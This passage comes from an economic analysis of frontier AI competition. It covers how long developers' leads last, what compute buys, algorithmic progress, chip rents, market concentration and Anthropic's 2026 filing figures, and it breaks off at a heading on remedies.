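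The general estimates in the table also predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that both models can do many of the coding and other tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. But these comparisons cover only released models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. Open-weight models probably trail the best available closed ones by about four to ten months, depending on the task.

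### Earning back the cost of training

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a month more than it costs to serve. After six months, a rival offers an equally good copy, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of serving. The developer has recovered $600 million and loses the other $400 million. In general, a developer with training cost F and monthly margin m recovers mT if the copy arrives after T months. It breaks even only if T is at least F/m, which is ten months in this example.

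| Delay before the copy arrives | Recovered | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $300 million | −$700 million |
| 4 months | $400 million | −$600 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | −$400 million |
| 10 months | $1 billion | 0 |
| 12 months | $1.2 billion | +$200 million |

Each extra month of lead is worth $100 million in this example, so a developer has good reason to turn away distillers even though they pay. At the midpoints of Chhabra's ranges, distillation would cut the developer's lead from 15 months to seven and a half, turning a $500 million profit into a $250 million loss.

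So far the example assumes that the rival can serve everyone who wants the copy, which would take as much computing capacity as the developer uses to serve those customers. Suppose instead that the rival has enough chips for only a share s of the customers, that the developer keeps its full margin on the rest, and that the model becomes obsolete after 12 months. The developer then earns $600 million before the copy arrives and $600 million × (1 − s) afterwards. If the rival can serve a quarter of the customers, the total is $1.05 billion, and the developer makes a small profit. If it can serve half, the total is $900 million. The developer breaks even when s is one-third.

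Scarce chips can therefore protect a developer's income even after its model has leaked. They protect it less when the weights are public, because every cloud company with suitable chips can serve the model, and the limit is then their combined capacity. The price of chips also matters. If rivals would have to spend $30 million a month more than the developer to serve the same customers, the developer can keep a monthly margin of $30 million without losing those customers. With a six-month delay, it would recover $780 million by the end of the year.

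Real developers also keep improving their models. By the time a copy arrives, they have usually released something better, so the copy competes mainly with the older version. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, when open-weight models were only months behind. Customers were evidently willing to pay a great deal for a lead of a few months, greater reliability, or a service with enough chips to handle their requests.

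## How much computing power matters once ideas are shared

Customers pay for a lead of a few months, but that lead could come from better methods, better data or more chips. The argument's third premise is that having more chips would keep some developers ahead even if everyone knew the same things. This depends on how much capability extra compute adds, and on whether new methods help large and small developers equally.

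### Effective compute

Effective compute is E = A × C, where A is the efficiency of a developer's methods and C is the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Researchers measure A by comparing a new method with an older one. If a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score with the old method and a quarter of that with the new one, the new method is four times as efficient.

Two developers that share the same methods differ only in computing power, C. In practice, leading developers keep new methods secret for a while, so the efficiency of their methods, A, also differs, and the ratio of their effective computing power is E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂). If methods improve by a factor of g each year and competitors learn of each improvement d years late, the leader's advantage in methods is A₁/A₂ = g^d.

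Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a g of about three, taken from Ho and colleagues (2024). At that rate, a six-month delay gives the leader a 1.7-fold advantage, less than it would gain by doubling its chips. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods 2.1 years ahead to draw level, but DeepSeek reproduced the main idea behind o1 in four months. Compute therefore seems to matter more than secrecy, at least between equally skilled developers. However, Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency differs by up to 60-fold between developers, so A is far from fully shared, whatever the reason.

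### The leader and the follower

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes what happens when all developers get more from the same spending. An investment i buys f_h(i) operations, which produce a model with performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. Either improvement has an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper and more developers can afford it, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. A developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could use 200 times as much effective compute as in 2017.

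Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a follower spends $100 million, and neither changes its budget. At the rates Barnett uses, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. The cost of a fixed capability then falls 3 × 1.3 = 3.9-fold a year. A model that costs $1 billion today will cost $256 million in a year and $66 million in two. It comes within the follower's budget after ln 10 / ln 3.9 = 1.7 years. By then the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective compute as it does today, so the follower is still 1.7 years behind.

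Budgets have not stayed fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If both developers keep up that pace, their effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year and the follower's delay shrinks to 11 months. If only the leader does, the follower still reaches today's frontier in 1.7 years, but by then the leader will have about 70 times its current effective compute.

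| Leader's budget relative to follower's | Delay if both budgets stay fixed | Delay if both increase compute 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 100 times | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 years | 2.8 years |

The follower's delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, so extending the lead quickly becomes expensive. If budgets stay fixed over time, a leader that spends ten times as much as the follower would have to spend a hundred times as much as the follower to double its lead. As the computing needed for a given capability falls, a legal threshold set in operations also covers fewer of the systems that have that capability.

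Some followers have caught up much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using one-eleventh of the compute. If methods were improving only threefold a year, a reduction that large should have taken about 2.2 years. Distillation may explain part of the difference, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. Methods may also have improved faster than threefold a year since the period Ho and colleagues studied, which ended in 2023.

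### What ten times the compute buys

Loss is the usual measure of a language model's performance in its main training stage, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then averaging the results over the text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, while one that always gives it 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

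No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable. The rest falls as a power of compute: L − L₀ = kC^(−α), where L₀ is the unavoidable part. Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093 for their small models, and cite another team's figure of 0.154. Ten times the compute would remove 19 percent of the avoidable loss at the lower figure and 30 percent at the higher one. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 1,700 times the compute at the lower figure and 90 times at the higher one.

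Even when extra compute lowers loss only slightly, it can greatly increase what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as loss, from capabilities, such as being able to solve a particular kind of coding problem. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly with compute. A follower's model with only slightly higher loss may therefore be unable to do something that the leader's model does easily.

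The value of a lead also depends on how much room for improvement remains. By the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute scores 31 percent when the leader scores 50 percent, but about 98 percent when the leader scores 99 percent. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. A customer who needs only to read digits has no reason to pay for a better model.

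In direct competition, however, a small lead can be worth a great deal. If two trading firms use AI to spot the same mispriced share, the firm with the slightly better model may take nearly all the profit. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leader can attract users early and so keep its advantage even after others have caught up technically.

### Methods that work better at scale

Writing E as A × C implies that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by investigating which inventions made the training of language models more efficient. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.83 a year. Compute in training runs grew roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period.

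They began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They then compared a version with all the improvements to an LSTM, the standard type of language model before the Transformer. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and designs that use only some of a model's weights for each word brought the total to about 76-fold. The gain Ho and colleagues had found was 290 times larger than this explained total.

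The next experiment explained much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and compared how fast their losses fell as compute increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder. Four later refinements of the Transformer, however, gave about the same gain at every size tested.

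They identified one other change whose value depends on scale. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, the researchers who built a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute on small training runs but more on large ones.

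Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the better balance between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total.

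If this is right, a method that everyone shares can still widen the gap between developers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as compute grows 4.1-fold. This implies that a developer with ten times a competitor's compute gained a little more than twice as much from switching to the Transformer. Two developers that were ten-fold apart before switching would end up about 22-fold apart, measured in the compute an LSTM would need to match their performance.

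They are still tenfold apart when measured in Transformer compute. So the switch raised the value of a lead in compute once, and the gap won't keep widening unless someone finds another method of the same kind. Gundlach and colleagues stress that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the old method used for comparison.

The extrapolation also covers a very wide range, since GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many weights as the largest Transformer in these experiments. The totals are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and developers have not spent years tuning large LSTMs as they have Transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the researchers vary the difference in slopes by 25 percent either way, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact multipliers.

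Unlike better model designs, better public data may help small developers most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while newer designs gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room for plenty of mediocre text. They also argue that newer designs help mainly by letting developers use more compute, because older designs tend to break down in very large runs. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' view that the benefits of new designs go mainly to developers with a lot of compute.

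### The compute needed to invent a method

Barnett studied how much computing power it takes to develop new methods. He listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. From the paper that introduced each innovation, he estimated how many operations the researchers had used and how powerful their hardware was. If the law had limited them to eight H100 chips, they could still have developed about half of the innovations. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have had about the same effect.

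Developing the Transformer took very little compute. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were about a hundredth as powerful as eight H100s. The training took around 4 × 10^19 operations, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than two million times as many. Other innovations needed many chips but very little computation. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s because its inventors had to show that it worked on a large cluster.

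Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, and most of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models. They also leave out methods that closed developers such as OpenAI keep secret. The innovations therefore took more compute than estimated, perhaps much more. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

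Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they could slow it substantially. Most of this disagreement disappears if we separate inventing a method from benefiting from it. A researcher with eight H100s could have invented the Transformer but would have gained much less from it than a company with thousands. Barnett also counts all innovations equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that a few produced most of the gains, so half of the innovations could account for a tenth of the progress or for most of it.

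They disagree about whether researchers with few chips can recognise a method that pays off only at large scale. The Transformer is evidence that they can, but they may sometimes fail, since later researchers found that Kaplan's team gave wrong advice about data in 2020 partly because it had experimented on models that were too small. A follower with few chips can probably produce good ideas, but is more likely to miss some of those that matter most at the frontier.

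### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

All the experiments above used small models or public information. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released frontier data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a part of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought developers urgently needed a shared measure for safety standards.

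In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the right next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it. Under the power law, the curve would have flattened if effective compute had kept growing at a steady rate.

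A, C or both must therefore have grown much faster than before, unless the measurements are misleading. The published chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would let outsiders separate the two.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that involves both computing power and better methods. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. It then put all of those methods into one model, called Spud, in about March 2026, and followed it with larger runs. The commenter treats this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is right, the jump came from applying two years of research in a single large training run, and the steep slope may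 not last.

Part of the jump might also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The post also notes that the test data were limited, but says the shape of the curve is probably not an artefact of the measurement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear. Two broad indexes of model capabilities show no matching break.

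One reason for the mismatch is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this objection to using loss as a limit on AI development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's data, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

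Reinforcement learning also needs chips, because a model has to make many attempts at each kind of problem, but it can be cheap for a follower. MiniMax reported spending only about half a million dollars on it for one model. A follower with a decent base model can catch up quickly when most progress comes from a new technique that is still cheap to apply, as DeepSeek did with R1. If most progress comes from larger pretraining runs, the developers with the largest clusters probably pull ahead. If the 2026 figures mark a lasting return to progress through pretraining, compute will affect how developers rank more than it did in 2024 and 2025.

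### When AI does the research

A company that can run copies of an AI model as researchers can turn computing power into research labour, and that labour into better methods. It then depends less on hiring the few people who know how to train frontier models. Its chips also have more uses, because they can run the AI researchers as well as the experiments those researchers design.

Experiments might become the bottleneck. If each one takes a week on 1,000 chips, a million extra researchers can choose better experiments but can't run more of them without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that additional AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into this limit. He takes this as evidence against economists who expected a severe bottleneck from the start, but thinks compute could still become one later. If it does, additional AI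 researchers would add little and chips for experiments would be worth even more.

Some people expect AI-run research to speed up by itself even if the number of chips stays the same. In many models, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of the efficiency of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

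Methods that pay off only at scale make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company uses 10^25 FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But suppose the company also tries the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP and finds that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. At that scale, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare models that are only months apart. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods over more than a decade of growth in compute, so the effect had far more time to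 build up. Davidson wants AI companies to publish results for their new methods at the previous year's scale, which would help show how large the correction is.

Faster research would also make secrets more valuable. At a threefold improvement a year, a secret kept for six months is worth a factor of 1.7 in effective compute. If AI researchers raised the rate to a hundredfold, the same secret would be worth as much as having ten times the chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, learning everything six months late, would then have a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, compared with about a seventeenth today. It would reach any given level of capability one year after the leader instead of 2.6 years after, but the leader would make far more progress in that one year than it now makes in 2.6.

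## Who gains market power from scarce computing power

Market power is the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing customers to competitors. AI developers don't necessarily have market power, even if chips are scarce, knowledge is shared, and capability depends on compute. A developer that rents its chips may have to accept whatever terms the chips' owner sets, and if it has no secrets, other developers can offer its customers a similar product.

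### Ten developers bidding for chips

Suppose ten developers all know the same methods. Supplying an hour on a chip costs the chip's owner $3, including a share of the purchase price, and a developer can use that hour to produce $10 worth of answers. Each developer could profitably use 200 chips, so together they want 2,000, but there are only 1,000.

At a rental price of $6, every developer makes $4 an hour on each chip and wants more chips than it can get. One of them offers $7. The others have to match it or lose chips, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $10. The developers then make almost nothing, while the owners earn a rent of about $7 an hour on top of their $3 cost.

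This can happen even with many owners. If a hundred companies owned ten chips each, none would accept $6 from one developer while another offered $9. Concentrated ownership matters more for how long the shortage lasts. A single owner has a reason to hold back new chips, while competing owners keep adding them as long as the price is above $3.

Once there are more than 2,000 chips, their owners have to compete for developers, and the price they charge falls towards $3. The developers keep the difference only briefly, because their models are equally good and they undercut one another until customers pay about $3 for answers that used to cost $10.

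Suppose one developer has a secret method, and the others can get only $5 worth of answers from a chip-hour. If chips are scarce, the others bid the price up to $5, so the developer with the secret pays $5 and keeps $5. If chips are plentiful and their owners compete, that developer pays only the $3 cost of supply and keeps $7. In general, let v₁ be what the best developer gets from a chip-hour, v₂ what the next-best one gets, and c the cost of supply. The best developer keeps v₁ − v₂ when chips are scarce and v₂ is above c, and up to v₁ − c when chips are plentiful.

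| Who knows the best method | Supply of chips | Rental price | Owner's rent | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers | Scarce | about $10 | about $7 | about $0 |
| One developer | Scarce | $5 | $2 | $5 |
| One developer | Plentiful | $3 | $0 | $7 |
| All ten developers | Plentiful | $3 | $0 | about $0 (customers gain) |

In the first row, compute is scarce and knowledge is shared, as in the usual argument. The developers earn nothing there, because a developer can earn a lasting profit only if it has something its competitors lack.

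### What lets a developer keep more

An old contract can let a developer gain from scarce computing power. A developer that agreed to pay $5 per chip-hour for five years, before bidding pushed the price to $10, saves $5 on every chip-hour while the contract lasts and the price stays at $10. The gain comes from holding cheap capacity, and the developer could make as much by subletting the chips if its contract allowed that. If the market price later drops to $4, the developer pays $1 per chip-hour more than newcomers do.

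A company that owns chips and also develops models, as Google does, collects the rent from owning the chips. This can make its AI laboratory look more profitable than it is. If the laboratory earns $10 from a chip-hour that an outside customer would have rented for $10, developing the model adds nothing to the company's profit. However, a company that designs its own chips saves the profit margin it would otherwise pay Nvidia.

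Customers may also find it expensive to switch developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a company that builds an application on one developer's AI model. The company learns through use where that model fails and how to adapt it, and much of this experience is useless with another model. If switching would cost the company the equivalent of $2 per chip-hour, the developer can charge up to $2 more per chip-hour than an equally good competitor. When this learning is strong enough, the developer in the paper's analysis charges a low fee at first to get customers used to its product and earns the money back later. A developer that charges low prices today may therefore still have market power in the future.

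A secret method gives a developer an advantage until competitors learn it. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a six-month lead in methods lets a developer get 1.7 times as much from the same computing power. If the same gain applied to serving customers, the developer would earn $17 from a chip-hour that earns everyone else $10, and it would keep the extra $7. Once the secret leaks, the developer needs a new one to regain its lead. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* calls this the Red Queen effect. Customers care how a model compares with the alternatives, so each competitor's improvement reduces the value of the models a developer already has. A leader that stops investing soon loses its advantage, so it spends much of what it earns from one secret on chips and researchers to find the next.

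### The case for a few large developers

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. They revised the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024).

Market power can come from economies of scale. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving each customer costs comparatively little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $1. The average cost per customer is $101 with ten million customers, $11 with a hundred million, and $2 with a billion. A newcomer with few customers has to charge more than the market leader or accept a loss.

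AI development also has economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies can. The same model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday. A developer that already has a good general model can enter another market for the price of some further training, while a specialist has to pay for its own model or rent one.

The cost of staying at the frontier also keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training runs roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers pay all developers a total of M each year beyond the cost of serving them, and each developer has to spend F a year to stay competitive. The market can then support at most M/F developers. If M is $100 billion and F is $10 billion, the limit is ten. If F then triples every year while M doubles, the market can support about three developers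 after three years.

Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or revenue will grow faster. They cite threefold growth in costs, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from competitors, but its growth shows that demand can grow faster than costs, even when costs are rising very fast.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, such as social networks. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. AI lacks one of its usual causes, because people who use ChatGPT gain little when others join. Other causes are present to some degree, such as customers' reluctance to switch and the training data that users' conversations provide. In *The Economics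 of Digital Intelligence Capital*, equal competition becomes unstable if developers learn from user data fast enough relative to how quickly the data go stale, and one company ends up with the market. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data are the main source of better models. They worry more that a leader could use its best model to speed up research on the next one.

Developments soon after their first paper didn't fit a natural monopoly. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had joined the leading group 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. The two economists now described the competition as fierce, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals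 the cost of supplying one more unit.

They still expect concentration if the market tips. But if a market can stay fiercely competitive for years before it tips, the competition of 2024 isn't evidence for or against the forecast. Better evidence is how many developers can still afford frontier training and whether the leaders' profit margins rise as others drop out.

### The case that profits will erode

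By contrast, Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that large-scale training gives no lasting advantage, because the text used is mostly public and the methods are published. He expects competition to push the price of models towards the cost of running them, and the profits to go to companies that build applications on the models.

Parts of Grogan's argument have held up poorly. He wrote in March 2026 that open models had reached the frontier, but they still trail the best closed models by about four to ten months. He also said returns to pretraining were declining, just as OpenAI's pretraining results began improving much faster. Anthropic, one of the companies he expected application makers to displace, has since multiplied its revenue. His argument is more convincing for models that are already a few months old, because open-weight developers offer close substitutes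 for them.

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of a word. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compiled 62 token prices from 2020 to 2026. GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost ten cents in February 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.6 years for the middle class, although individual prices varied widely around these trends. Prices for the most expensive class did not fall steadily.

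Falling prices don't necessarily mean falling profits, because costs fell too. Du attributes nearly all of the decline in costs to better software and model design. The prices of reasoning models are a more direct sign of competition. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, and in January 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, with similar abilities, for 55 cents.

Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. That doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek may have sold at a loss or had a model that was cheaper to run. But a competitor that charges 96 percent less for a similar product makes a high price harder to defend. The prices Du cites fit a market in which developers can charge a lot for their newest models and much less once others have caught up.

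### Why measures of concentration disagree

Du also calculates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. OpenAI's decline alone took 65² − 34² = 3,069 points off the index, more than the total fall of 2,472. Its competitors' contribution rose from 333 points to 930, so some of them have become large.

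Du calls the market, which scores 2,086, moderately concentrated, using the 2010 threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current American threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated.

Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,150 for July 2026, lower than Du's figure mainly because the largest provider in his data has a share of only 19 percent. That share adds 361 points to the index, while OpenAI's 34 percent in Du's data adds 1,156. Akimitsu's data come from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily switch between models and so are probably less likely to stay with one developer.

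The result also depends on which companies count as separate. Korinek and Vipra report that ChatGPT had 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had 30 percent, mostly by selling products that used OpenAI's models. Counted as two companies, they add 39² + 30² = 2,421 points, but counted as a single supplier, they add 69² = 4,761. The first figure is more useful for judging how many sellers a customer can choose from, and the second for judging how many developers the market depends on.

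All these measures leave out profit. A developer with a third of the market can still lose money if its customers can easily leave and its chip suppliers can raise their prices.

### Who kept the money in 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives an unusually detailed view of a developer's finances. The figures below come from Nolan.

| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
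| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The operating loss makes the business look worse than it is because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes them, along with stock-based pay. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge the company recorded because its convertible notes had become more valuable.

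Even so, revenue grew by 47 percent and the adjusted margin fell, although economies of scale would normally raise it. Nolan attributes the drop largely to expensive short-term compute, as the bidding example predicts for a developer that needs more chips during a shortage. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is only about 3.5 percent of its sales, so the price of chips probably hurt Anthropic more in that quarter than the price of competing models.

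Nvidia's margins are much higher than Anthropic's. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its gross margin was about 75 percent, so products that sold for $10 cost about $2.50 to make. After research and other operating expenses, Nvidia kept about $6.20. Anthropic would keep $1.50 on the same sales at its adjusted margin. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and Anthropic is spending heavily to grow, but it fits the prediction that chip suppliers do better than developers.

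Nvidia has profited more than any other company from the shortage of compute, but its profits don't come only from physical scarcity. It owns no chip factories, and much of its advantage comes from its chip designs and from CUDA, the software that many AI engineers use to program its chips. These are forms of knowledge, and they give Nvidia market power because it has kept others from easily copying them.

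Investors nevertheless expect developers to do well. Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. That valuation makes sense only if Anthropic's profits grow enormously, which would require either market power or an extremely large market.

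Anthropic has bet heavily on that growth, with spending commitments of $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Long commitments will protect Anthropic from the next round of bidding if demand keeps growing, but otherwise the owners of the chips will have passed much of their risk to it.

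### Suppliers that invest in developers

Chip and cloud companies have also bought stakes in the developers they supply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). These three companies can therefore be Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, distributors and competitors at the same time.

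Grogan describes the arrangement as circular. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on the investor's machines, and the investor records the spending as revenue. The developer's higher costs then help justify a larger investment at a higher valuation. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. By February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions because the shares had no market price.

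The cost of such an investment to the cloud company depends on the supply of chips. Suppose it invests $10 million, and the developer spends all of it on chip-hours that rent for $10 each and cost the company $3 each to supply. The stake then costs the company about $3 million if the chips would otherwise have sat idle, but the full $10 million if another customer would have rented them at the same price. The second case was probably more common during the shortage of 2026. The money also doesn't just circulate between cloud companies and developers, since Anthropic's revenue comes largely from selling models to customers.

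Ties like these can distort competition in two ways. A cloud company may reserve scarce chips for the developer it partly owns and leave that developer's competitors short, which economists call foreclosure. It may also compete less hard against that developer. If Google owned 10 percent of a developer and took away a customer worth $100 in profit, Google would lose $10 through its shares, so it would gain only $90.

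The contracts can also give a supplier influence over how a developer grows. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent. The Broadcom notes cover chip rent, and their 9 percent interest compounds rather than being paid in cash, so any unpaid balance would double in about eight years.

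A developer with several suppliers is in a stronger position. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" the company once Microsoft had competing models of its own. OpenAI has since rented computing power from other companies too. Anthropic has arranged for Amazon to supply up to five gigawatts of extra capacity and for Google and Broadcom to supply another five, and it rents chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor. It also sells its models through the three largest cloud services. If one supplier raises its price, Anthropic can move some of its work elsewhere, though Amazon remains its main provider and moving takes time when every supplier is short of chips.

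Developers sometimes set conditions of their own. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its competitors. Nvidia had nevertheless invested in Anthropic by June 2026, so such a condition seems to have limited effect on a company whose chips developers need.

### Remedies for concentrated power

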